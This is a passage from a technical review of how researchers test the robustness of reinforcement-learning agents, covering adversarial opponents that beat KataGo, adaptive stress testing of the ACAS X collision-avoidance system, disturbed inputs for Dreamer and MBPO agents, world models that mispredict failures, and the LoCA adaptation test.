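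A search of only eight visits per move cut this opponent's win rate to 15%. The rate went back up to 88% when the opponent simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, so the benefit of a small search depends on whether the opponent anticipates it. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was forbidden to pass too early.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the modified version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new opponent won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97% is clear. Even on a powerful home computer, ten million visits take over an hour per move.

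This opponent plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. Since amateurs can beat it, the games KataGo loses to it are winnable, and those defeats are agent errors.

### What transferred to other programs

The black-box evidence comes from games against programs whose networks the attacker never queried. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. But the attacking program loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would not normally win any games against superhuman programs.

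People transferred the method much more successfully. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the recorded games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have repeated this against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

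So a tester can use one program to find a weakness and then check for it in others by observing only their moves. But these results don't show whether a tester without grey-box access could have found the weakness.

### What KataGo misjudges

The winning strategy lures KataGo into surrounding a small enemy group with a large ring of its own stones. The opponent then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which an amateur would find easy, but it treats the ring as safe until too late. For most of the game, it predicts a win with over 99% confidence. This confidence often drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the ring.

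KataGo's developer suggested that the network may evaluate a group's safety from small parts of it, and that this fails for large rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by training a Go agent with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. After further training against the new agent, the opponent still won 78% of games, even when the agent used 65,536 visits per move. The convolutional design is therefore not the sole cause.

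### Attempted repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions with such rings. The new versions defended well against the original opponent, but further training produced new opponents that beat them.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat the opponents from the earlier rounds but not the newest ones.

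The table shows the opponents' win rates at two search budgets. Each opponent trained specifically against the version of KataGo in its row.

| Version of KataGo | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% (4,096 visits) | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds, final opponent | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |
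| After nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |

All five opponents use variations of the ring. A sixth found a different trick against the December 2023 version and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The trick leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. This trick also works less well when KataGo searches more.

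The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, but Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against a fixed opponent and much harder to defend against one that can adapt.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They report that it handles ring patterns better and raises the win rate in 19-by-19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. Tseng and colleagues describe a closely related network as more robust on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. Tests on known positions don't measure how well such a network would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

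The environment can also change after training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) study this case in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. They report that a few simple changes to the standard AlphaZero method improve performance significantly, even with a small search budget. The networks in their work no longer suit the environment, whereas KataGo's errors with rings occur under the rules it trained on.

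### Looking inside the search tree

A black-box tester can see that KataGo lost a ring of stones, but needs its value estimates to know that they predicted a win. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) shows how much more a tester can learn from the search tree. It adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, to an agent that plays the strategy game Tug-of-War. The agent uses a learned model to look two decisions ahead.

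Testers write rules that the agent's predictions should obey. For example, a base can never regain health, and swapping the top and bottom halves of the map should swap the predictions. A database query then finds every violation in the search tree.

Lam and colleagues examined one game that the agent lost. The agent predicted 103,520 transitions during the game, and in 26,540 of them (about 26%) the enemy's top base regained health. In another 6,311 violations, an enemy base lost health although the agent had no buildings to produce attacking troops. A black-box tester would have seen only the agent's 29 purchasing decisions and the defeat.

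In a separate study, seven graduate students who had never seen the game wrote 126 rules in sessions of about two hours. Lam and colleagues judged 98 of them correct and another 12 worth investigating. The remaining 16 were wrong, so a tester has to check the rules before concluding that the agent is faulty.

A false prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. This agent won 80% to 90% of its games against model-free opponents. Lam and colleagues didn't measure how often a violation changed its choice, but a tester could do so by correcting the false predictions, repeating the search and checking whether the agent chooses differently.

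The method also needs a search tree that people can read, so it does not work for MuZero, which searches over learned internal states that have no clear human meaning. For such agents, full access to the tree may reveal little more than black-box testing does.

### Which errors more search removes

More search helps most when a mistake has consequences within a few moves. If KataGo passes too early, the opponent's pass ends the game, and the search uses the actual result instead of an estimate. The opponent whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% relies on KataGo filling the last liberty of its own group, which the opponent can punish on the next move.

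A mistake in the value network can survive the search because the search averages the network's estimates, and averaging removes errors only if they are independent. If the estimates for 1,000 positions have independent random errors of typically 0.4, their average will be off by only about 0.013. But if all the positions contain the same ring and the network overrates each of them by 0.4, the average will also be 0.4 too high.

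The search can correct this error only by reaching positions where the opponent has already captured the ring. Suppose the capture takes ten moves, five by each player. If each of the opponent's five moves gets a tenth of the visits that reach the position before it, and the search always finds KataGo's expected replies, one visit in 100,000 reaches the capture. That is about 100 visits out of ten million, but probably none out of 4,096. Once the search finds the capture, it sends more visits there, but by then it may be too late to save the ring. This would explain why KataGo often detects the danger just before the capture, and why even a very large search budget reduces these defeats but does not eliminate them.

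More search can even lead to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this for a family of artificial games in which every wrong move loses, even when the search has perfect estimates. However, their proof requires the constant that controls exploration to be very large. For a search of 100 positions, it has to be at least 330, which makes the search spread its visits almost evenly over all moves. They also observed the effect in experiments with other artificial games, but those experiments are not evidence that KataGo gets worse with more search.

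A black-box tester can look for the cause of a failure by replaying the same position with search budgets of 1, 10, 100 and more visits. If the failure soon disappears as the budget grows, the original search was probably too short. If it persists at very large budgets, the value network is a likely cause, although the policy network could also give the right move such a low probability that the search rarely tries it.

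The search budget is harder to interpret in matches against trained opponents, because they learn to exploit mistakes that KataGo makes at the budgets used in their training. The ring strategy may work so well at large budgets partly because Wang and colleagues raised KataGo's budget to 131,072 visits while training the opponent.

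## Testing agents that use a model in continuous domains

A Go program can use the rules of the game to compute exactly what each move does. Nobody can write equally exact rules for aircraft or walking robots, so an agent that uses a model in these domains works from an approximation, which engineers can supply or the agent can learn from experience.

### A supplied model: ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the older collision-warning system for large aircraft. Its engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and used it to compute in advance which advice has the lowest expected cost in each situation. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation and looks up the advice, so it does no tree search. But AIProbe's ACAS Xu agents learned their policies with PPO.

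The advice comes from a short list that includes "do not descend" and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", but the aircraft's positions and speeds are continuous. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In about six million simulated encounters, one prototype of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly 20% lower than TCAS's.

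Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched prototypes of ACAS X for these rare failures with a method they had first published in 2015. They looked for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a near collision:

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), provided that s_T is in E.

Here s_t is the state of the simulator at step t, x_t is the disturbance at that step, and E is the set of near collisions. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following advice. The likelihood matters because a tester can defeat almost any collision-avoidance system by letting a pilot swerve at the last moment.

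To find such a sequence, Lee and colleagues gave the search a reward of log p(x_t | s_t) at every step. At the end of the encounter, they added a bonus R_E if there was a near collision and otherwise subtracted the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher sum of logarithms means a more likely sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the search prioritizes finding a near collision over likelihood.

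The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so Lee and colleagues couldn't save a moment in an encounter and return to it. They could, however, control the simulator's random seeds. Their search used these seeds as its moves:

1. Reset the simulator to the fixed start of the encounter.
2. Choose a seed for the next second of flight, which determines what the pilots do. If fewer than 0.5 · N^0.85 seeds have been tried at this point, where N is the number of earlier visits, draw a new one. Otherwise, pick the seed with the highest Q + 100 · √(ln N / n), where Q is its average total reward so far and n is how often the search has tried it.
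3. After reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and draw random seeds until the encounter ends.
4. Update the averages along the path, and keep the sequence of seeds with the highest reward so far.
5. Repeat, for 2,000 runs in the two-aircraft tests.

After 2,000 runs, the limit in step 2 allows about 320 different seeds for the first second, so the search returns to promising seeds instead of always drawing new ones. Replaying a sequence of seeds from the start reproduces the same encounter, so the search does not need to save the state.

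### The near collisions it found

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to near collisions and then steered the search towards them, so the 18% and 25% are not failure rates. A near collision may still have been possible in the encounters where the search found none.

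The failures included these types:

- The aircraft cross in altitude after ACAS X gives its advice but before the pilot reacts, which takes five seconds in the simulation. The pilot then climbs from below the other aircraft.
- One aircraft turns, climbs or descends unusually fast, which leaves little time to respond.
- A pilot at first does the opposite of what ACAS X advises.
- Two aircraft are about to pass at different altitudes when one suddenly climbs or dives towards the other.
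- Three aircraft exchange contradictory messages about who should climb, and all receive advice to fly at the same vertical rate.

The three-aircraft case is the clearest fault in the system. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and its developers already knew that this could go wrong with three. A sudden dive is harder to classify as a fault because, given the pilot's delay and the limits of the aircraft, there may be no advice that could still prevent the collision. ACAS X could intervene earlier, but it would also interrupt many flights that were never in danger.

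To find failures that were more likely to be avoidable, Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best sequences from each. They found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 starting situations, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS had kept the aircraft apart by giving advice earlier.

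TCAS's success doesn't quite prove that ACAS X could have avoided the collision. The same seeds produce the same pilot behaviour only until the two systems give different advice. The pilots may then manoeuvre differently, so TCAS may have had an easier encounter.

A supplied model also doesn't help if the system misjudges the current situation. ACAS X receives the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 feet and must estimate how fast that aircraft is climbing. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain why ACAS X gave earlier advice than TCAS in one encounter where only TCAS failed.

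*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, autonomous driving and language models. It also notes that the method gives no guarantees, because it may not cover every scenario.

### Where errors enter a learned model

If the agent learns its model, the predicted dynamics can be wrong too. The effect depends on how the agent uses the model.

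Dreamer's internal state consists of a memory of earlier steps and a random part that represents what the memory leaves uncertain. The agent updates this state with each new observation. The actor trains on trajectories that the world model generates without observations, starting from internal states inferred from real experience. A value network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the last generated step. If the world model wrongly predicts that a risky movement ends well, the actor learns to make that movement.

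TD-MPC2 has five learned parts. An encoder turns the observation into an internal state z, and the other four predict the next internal state, the reward, the long-term value and a good action. Hansen and colleagues score a sequence of H actions by

R(z_0, a_0) + γR(z_1, a_1) + … + γ^(H−1)R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H),

where R is the predicted reward and Q the long-term value. Some of the candidate sequences come from the action predictor, and each search starts from the plan left over from the previous step.

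The planner chooses plans with high scores, so it tends to choose plans that the model overrates. If 500 plans are equally good and each score has an independent random error of typically 1 point, the highest score will be about 3 points too high. If some plans are dangerous, such an error may lead the planner to choose one.

MBPO (model-based policy optimisation; Janner et al., 2019) learns several transition models from real experience. It uses them to simulate short trajectories from states the agent has visited, and trains the policy on the results. After training, the policy normally chooses actions without using the models.

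The table shows when an error in each part can affect the agent:

| Source of error | Dreamer | TD-MPC2 | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| State estimate | at every step, and memory can carry the error forward | at every step, but each new observation gives a fresh estimate | the policy reads the observation directly |
| Predicted dynamics | mainly in training, though part of the model also updates the memory | in training and when choosing actions | in training |
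| Reward or value | in training | in training and when choosing actions | in training |
| Policy | when choosing actions | when proposing plans | when choosing actions |

A black-box tester sees only the result, such as a robot falling, but can look for indirect signs of the cause. If a Dreamer agent's memory is at fault, the failure may depend on how the robot reached its current position, so the tester can bring it to the same position by two routes and compare what happens next. With TD-MPC2, the tester can change the number of plans or the planning horizon, if the program offers these settings. If considering more plans makes the robot fail more often, the planner may be exploiting errors in its model. The tester can't distinguish an error that only affected training, as in MBPO, from any other flaw in a learned policy.

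### Disturbing what Dreamer agents see

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family by disturbing their camera images. The agents share a basic structure but learn to interpret images in different ways. The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld collection and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), such as walking and balancing a pole.

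Zhang and colleagues used random noise and five kinds of targeted disturbance designed to change or blur the agent's choice of action, lower its value estimates, or disrupt its internal state and predictions. The targeted disturbances require full access to the agent's internals, but the random noise requires none. The noise alters the image the agent receives, as a noisy camera would, and leaves the environment itself unchanged.

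The score for each condition is the agent's average performance over a range of disturbance sizes, including zero, where 1 is full marks. The targeted columns below give the results for disturbances that make the world model's predictions disagree with what it infers from the image:

| Agent | MetaWorld, undisturbed | MetaWorld, random | MetaWorld, targeted | DMC, undisturbed | DMC, random | DMC, targeted |
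|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Under random noise, Dreamer-Pro kept about two-thirds of its undisturbed performance, while the other agents kept 84% to 93%. The gap was smaller on four DMC tasks with a narrower range of noise, where Dreamer-Pro scored 0.86 and the others scored 0.87 to 0.91. Having a world model therefore doesn't by itself explain an agent's result under noise.

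Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each targeted disturbance did the most damage across the 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the value estimate was the most damaging in 32 combinations, and making the action uncertain was the most damaging in 28. The two disturbances aimed specifically at the world model were the most damaging in only four each.

The result for value estimates is surprising, because a Dreamer agent doesn't use its critic when it acts. The more likely explanation is that an image that lowers the critic's estimate also distorts the internal state the actor uses to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a wrong estimate can lead the agent to avoid useful actions, but the disturbances came after training, when the critic no longer influences the actor.

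Disturbing the first half of an episode generally did more harm than disturbing the second half. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that errors persist in the agent's memory. But an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls early has less time left to earn reward. The benchmark includes no model-free agent, so it can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether Dreamer agents are unusually fragile.

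On one DMC task, targeted disturbances computed for one agent also harmed the other three. So a tester might learn something about a closed agent from disturbances computed for an open one.

### The same agent with and without planning

In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tested MBPO agents in two simulated tasks after changing the physics. In Hopper, they changed the robot's torso mass and the friction. In Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, they changed the damping and the gear ratio. They trained five agents per task under normal conditions and ran each for 20 episodes per setting.

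Each agent acted in three ways:

- The trained policy chose actions alone, as MBPO normally does.
- A planner adapted from TD-MPC2 improved on the policy's choices by looking ahead in the learned model.
- The same planner assumed that each step would turn out somewhat worse than the model predicted.

For the pessimistic version, Herremans and colleagues searched, for each predicted next state s′, for a shift δ that minimises V(s′ + δ), where V is the learned value function. They limited the size of δ, so the planner accounted only for bad outcomes close to the predicted state.

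Pessimistic planning reduced the loss of reward in all the changed environments, while ordinary planning clearly helped only in Reacher. This makes sense because the learned model still describes the original robot. If the torso is heavier than the model assumes, planning further ahead with the wrong mass may not lead to better actions. Pessimistic planning can help even when the new mass is unknown, because it steers the robot away from states where a small error would lose a lot of reward.

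Both planners also stopped simulating when the agent's learned models disagreed too much about the next state. Without this rule, the pessimistic planner did worse in Reacher than the policy alone. In Hopper, planning further ahead helped at first, but beyond about 70 steps the prediction errors grew uncontrollably. These results are direct evidence that planning with an inaccurate learned model can make an agent's behaviour worse.

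Like the comparison of KataGo's search budgets, this one changes only how the agent chooses its actions, so it isolates the effect of planning at decision time. It doesn't measure the effect of training with a model, because all three versions were trained with one. A PPO agent and a TD-MPC2 agent would also differ in their networks and training data, so a difference in their results could have many causes.

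Comparing an agent's reward with and without pessimistic planning also provides some evidence about whether a loss was avoidable. A heavier robot may be unable to earn as much reward whatever it does. But if the same agent earns more when it plans pessimistically, at least part of the original loss was avoidable.

Herremans and colleagues measured average reward, not failures, so their results don't show whether planning prevents falls, or which ones. They also tuned the planner's settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, which may have favoured the pessimistic version. They tested the approach on two fairly simple tasks, which can't show how well it would work elsewhere.

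Planning also slows down testing. In Hopper, the simulated robot needs a new action every 0.008 seconds, but choosing one took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds with a 20-step lookahead. Planning alone would therefore take at least 90 seconds in a 1,000-step episode, and the main experiments used a longer lookahead of 40 steps.

### World models that miss failures

A planner can avoid a bad action only if its model predicts a worse result for that action than for a good one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested whether large world models for robot arms do this. They took successful demonstrations and changed the robot's actions from some point on, for instance by making it release an object too early. They ran the altered actions to see whether they failed, then had the model predict the outcome of the same actions.

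One of these models, Cosmos Policy, gives a value between 0 and 1 for how well a task will go. Xu and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a predicted success. The table shows the results of the released version on four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark:

| Task set | Failures scored as successes | Successes scored as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| Spatial | 65.7% | 63.4% |
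| Object | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% | 0.3% |

In all four sets, the model predicted success more often for failures than for actual successes. The basic problem is that its predictions barely depended on whether the actions worked, rather than optimism, since it predicted failure for almost everything in LIBERO-10. The low values in LIBERO-10 may be partly due to how the model learned, because its target values for successful episodes are smaller when more steps remain, and these tasks are long.

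Xu and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot arm using Ctrl-World, a model that predicts video. They compared each predicted outcome with recordings of a successful and a failed attempt. After the model was adapted to the scene using only successful demonstrations, its predictions for 65 of 71 failures looked more like the successful recording than the failed one. This measure probably overstates the problem, because in a separate set of 15 failures it classified 13 predictions as successful, but human raters agreed on only eight.

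In LIBERO-Goal, further training on verified failures reduced the share of failures scored as successes to 30%, compared with 80% after the same amount of training on the original data. The share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often in general. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations entirely absent from the original training data.

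Training Cosmos Policy on failures improved its predictions but not its success rate. The released version completed 98.7% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks, although its predicted values hardly distinguished success from failure. After training on failures, it completed 96.6%, about the same as after extra training on the original data (96.8%). The policy can evidently choose good actions without accurate value predictions. Inaccurate predictions matter more when an agent uses them to choose between plans, or when a tester uses them as a surrogate, as DreamTest does with its own world model.

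Xu and colleagues did not test Dreamer or TD-MPC2. These agents learn by trial and error and usually fail many times during training, so their models may recognise failure better than models that learn largely from demonstrations. But even a well-trained agent can have encountered very few examples of a rare failure.

### Prediction error as a warning signal

An agent with a world model can also compare its predictions with what happens next. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, did this with DreamerV3 agents. At each step, they had the world model predict the next 16 observations, then waited for the real ones and calculated the average error:

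e_t = (1/16) Σ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|, with the sum running from i = 1 to 16,

where x̂ is the predicted observation and x the real one. They calculated the error in predicted reward in the same way.

One experiment increased gravity by 50% while a simulated robot was walking. The robot dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up, and the error rose with each fall. Another experiment tripled the gear ratio in the elbow of a robot arm holding a ball in place, and the observation error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. In a third, hitting a real quadcopter in flight with a broomstick produced a clear peak in the error.

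Turning these signals into an alarm is harder. When the robot arm first picked up the ball, under normal conditions, the error peaked at about 1.5, well above its level after the fault. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the fault would therefore also have gone off during normal operation. In other experiments, Domberg and Schildbach could often see the change in individual measurements but couldn't distinguish it from noise in the average error. They report example runs but not how often the method detects a change or raises a false alarm.

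The error may also come too late to prevent a failure. The full error is available only 16 steps after the prediction, and in the walking experiment it rose as the robot fell. A large error does not necessarily mean that the agent is about to fail, either. The quadcopter regained its balance, and the error returned to its earlier level.

Prediction error can miss failures too. An agent can walk into an obstacle while its world model predicts every step correctly. Prediction error shows only that something unexpected happened, so testers still need an oracle to decide whether the agent failed.

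This method needs the agent's own world model, so it is not a strict black-box test. The model must also be able to reconstruct observations, as DreamerV3's can. TD-MPC2 predicts only internal states and rewards, so a tester would have to compare those instead. Without internal access, a tester could train a separate world model on recorded episodes and monitor its errors. These errors could show that the environment had changed, but not whether the agent's own model made the same errors.

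## Comparing failures across agent types

To compare how two types of agent fail, a researcher needs agents of both types that have faced the same tests, preferably on the same task. Giral, Gomez and Le Clainche (2024), in *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained both a Dreamer agent and model-free agents to chase a drone. Most other studies tested only one type, or gave each type a different task. The table sorts the main ones by type of agent and type of action:

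| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Kang and colleagues ran six test methods on a Mountain Car agent; Tappler and colleagues tested Super Mario agents at boundary states; Anand and colleagues ran AIProbe on three tasks | Kang and colleagues ran the same six methods on a walking and a driving agent; Uesato and colleagues predicted falls of a humanoid; Anand and colleagues ran AIProbe on a walking agent; Giral and colleagues disturbed TQC with wind and sensor noise |
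| Model-based | Anand and colleagues ran AIProbe on the Lava planner; Lan and colleagues added stones to Go positions; Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo; Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues stress-tested ACAS X | Zhang, Tan and colleagues disturbed the images that Dreamer agents receive; Herremans and colleagues changed the physics for MBPO agents; Giral and colleagues disturbed DreamerV3 with wind and sensor noise |

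No method in the table covers all four cells. AIProbe covers three, as do MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, because Anand and colleagues compared them with AIProbe on the same five tasks. None of the three was tested on a model-based agent with continuous actions. Both continuous cells include the wind and sensor noise from the drone study, while the Go tests appear in only one cell because they depend on the game's rules.

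Testing two types of agent with the same method isn't enough to compare their failures if the tasks differ, as they did for AIProbe's planner and its PPO agents. Changing KataGo's search budget, or running MBPO with and without planning, keeps the task the same but compares two ways of running one agent rather than two types of agent.

### DreamerV3 and TQC in a drone chase

In the drone study, a simulated fixed-wing aircraft has to catch another one. The agent sets four continuous controls 12 times per second, for up to 2,000 steps. It earns 2,000 points for a catch and loses 2,000 for flying too low, which ends the episode. It also loses up to one point per step, depending on the distance to the target. A return close to 2,000 therefore means a quick catch.

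Giral and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and TQC for one million steps each, in calm air and with accurate sensors. During training, the target either changed course at fixed intervals or manoeuvred when the pursuer came close. The tests added a target that moved at random and one that a person controlled. The wind consisted of random gusts with a standard deviation of 45 feet per second in each direction, and the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 on readings that mostly range from −1 to 1. These are the mean returns, with 100 episodes per strategy:

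| Target | Agent | Undisturbed | Wind | Sensor noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes course at intervals | DreamerV3 | 1,869 | 1,842 | 1,748 | 1,795 |
| | TQC | 1,843 | 1,778 | 1,572 | 1,585 |
| Reacts to the pursuer | DreamerV3 | 1,909 | 1,670 | 1,823 | 1,867 |
| | TQC | 1,798 | 1,715 | 1,357 | 1,408 |
| Moves at random (new) | DreamerV3 | 1,849 | 1,830 | 1,628 | 1,821 |
| | TQC | 1,420 | 1,402 | −330 | −581 |
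| Controlled by a person (new) | DreamerV3 | 1,876 | 1,836 | 1,714 | 1,746 |
| | TQC | 1,543 | 1,490 | 502 | 543 |

Wind barely changed either agent's average return, except that DreamerV3's fell by 239 points against the reactive target. The simulator drew new gusts at every time step, so they would largely cancel out within seconds. A steady crosswind could be a harder test.

Sensor noise revealed a clear difference between the agents, especially with the two new targets. The study reports returns instead of failures, but we can roughly estimate failure rates by assuming that a catch earns about 1,850 points and a failed chase about −2,000. By this estimate, sensor noise raised TQC's failure rate against the random target from about 11% to 57%, and DreamerV3's from almost zero to about 6%.

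Giral and colleagues write that TQC was unable to catch the random target under sensor noise, but their figures show that it must have done so in some episodes. An episode without a catch earns between −4,000 and 0 points. If every episode had ended without a catch, a mean of −330 would limit the standard deviation to about 1,100, but the paper reports 1,711. Chance also seems to have affected the results, since DreamerV3 did better against all four targets with wind and noise together than with noise alone.

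The most likely reason for DreamerV3's advantage is its memory. TQC chose each action from the current readings alone, while DreamerV3 could combine them with earlier ones. Averaging 16 readings with independent errors would reduce an error of 0.25 to about 0.06 if the aircraft stayed still, but they move between readings. Giral and colleagues credit both the memory and training inside the world model. They would have needed to test a TQC agent with a recurrent network to separate the two effects.

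Other differences between the agents complicate the comparison. Giral and colleagues tuned TQC's settings but left DreamerV3 at its defaults. TQC was already weaker against the new targets before they added any disturbance. Because DreamerV3 acts without looking ahead, the experiment provides no evidence about planning at decision time.

The third agent, SAC, shows how much two model-free agents can differ. Against the target that changes course at intervals, SAC averaged only 27 points, compared with 1,843 for TQC and 1,869 for DreamerV3. SAC scored this low even though Giral and colleagues had given it an extra 500,000 steps of practice on an easier target. If they had compared DreamerV3 only with SAC, the model-based agent would have looked far better than the model-free one, even without wind or noise.

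### What the 2019 noise benchmark compares

In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) tested 11 model-based and four model-free algorithms on 18 continuous-control tasks. They also added random noise to observations and actions, but their noise results for HalfCheetah, a running robot, cover eight model-based methods and no model-free ones. The benchmark therefore compares the two types only without noise.

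The noise results can still show whether planning helps. The table gives the change in average return for the six methods that learned their model and two that used the simulator's true dynamics. The number after each kind of noise is its standard deviation.

| Method | Use of the model | Observation noise 0.1 | Observation noise 0.01 | Action noise 0.1 | Action noise 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
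| PETS | plans each action | −33% | −14% | −13% | −13% |
| RS | plans each action | −65% | 0% | +6% | +5% |
| MB-MPO | trains a policy | −35% | 0% | −7% | +2% |
| ME-TRPO | trains a policy | −82% | −39% | −42% | −7% |
| SLBO | trains a policy | −81% | +13% | +45% | −33% |
| SVG | trains a policy | −100% | −28% | −51% | −93% |
| PETS with true dynamics | plans each action | −89% | −38% | −22% | −11% |
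| iLQG with true dynamics | plans each action | −101% | −91% | −88% | −86% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that replanning at every step compensates for noise, because performance dropped less for PETS and RS than for ME-TRPO and SLBO. But MB-MPO, which doesn't plan when it acts, tolerated noise about as well as PETS. The two methods that are given the true dynamics also replan at every step, and they lost about 90% or more of their reward under the stronger observation noise. As with ACAS X, a good model doesn't help an agent that misjudges its current situation.

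Some of the differences are probably due to chance. SVG lost more with the weaker action noise than with the stronger, and SLBO gained 45% with the stronger but lost 33% with the weaker. Wang and colleagues trained only four agents per method, and the returns of the four PETS agents had a standard deviation of 880, so PETS's drop of 385 points under weak observation noise may be chance too. The researchers attribute some of the gains to noise encouraging exploration, which implies that the noise was present during training. If so, the results measure how well each method learns in a noisy environment, whereas the drone study disturbed agents that had already been trained.

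### Can behaviour reveal whether an agent uses a model?

An agent with a model should in principle be able to learn that one route has become worse and change its plans everywhere. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test around this idea, called Local Change Adaptation:

1. Train the agent in an environment with two end points. Reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2.
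2. Reduce the reward at T1 to 1. Let the agent continue learning, but only from starts close to T1, in a zone it can't leave without ending the episode.
3. Start the agent elsewhere and see whether it now heads for T2.

In the grid task, the discount factor is 0.97, so doubling a reward makes up for about 22 extra steps. At first, T1 is the better goal from almost everywhere, but T2 becomes the better goal after the reward at T1 changes. The agent needs no new experience of the rest of the grid to work this out, because nothing else has changed.

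To score the agent, van Seijen and colleagues pause its training at regular intervals during the third stage and measure the share f of test episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. LoCA regret is (1 − f) times the number of training steps between tests, summed over all tests. For example, if tests every 500 steps give shares of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, the regret is 500 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 900 steps. An agent that adapts perfectly has a regret of zero.

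These are the results in the grid:

| Method | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full planning over the grid | 0 |
| One-step model, updates only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Two-step model, updates only the current state's value | 24.9 |
| Five-step model, updates only the current state's value | 34.8 |
| Sarsa (model-free) | 14.9 |
| Q-learning (model-free) | 39.5 |

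The two-step and five-step models did worse than model-free Sarsa. A prediction more than one step ahead depends on what the agent does in between, and these models learned their predictions while the agent was still heading for T1, so the predictions reflected the old policy.

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero in a Mountain Car task with a second end point at the bottom of the valley. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. With less random exploration in its search and a longer training horizon for its model, MuZero's regret was 6,120, which is too close to Sarsa's to tell them apart, given the variation between runs. They couldn't score PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that plans each action with a learned model, because it never learned the task.

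In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They call a method adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return both before the change and after further training only near T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm task with two targets and camera images as input. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted.

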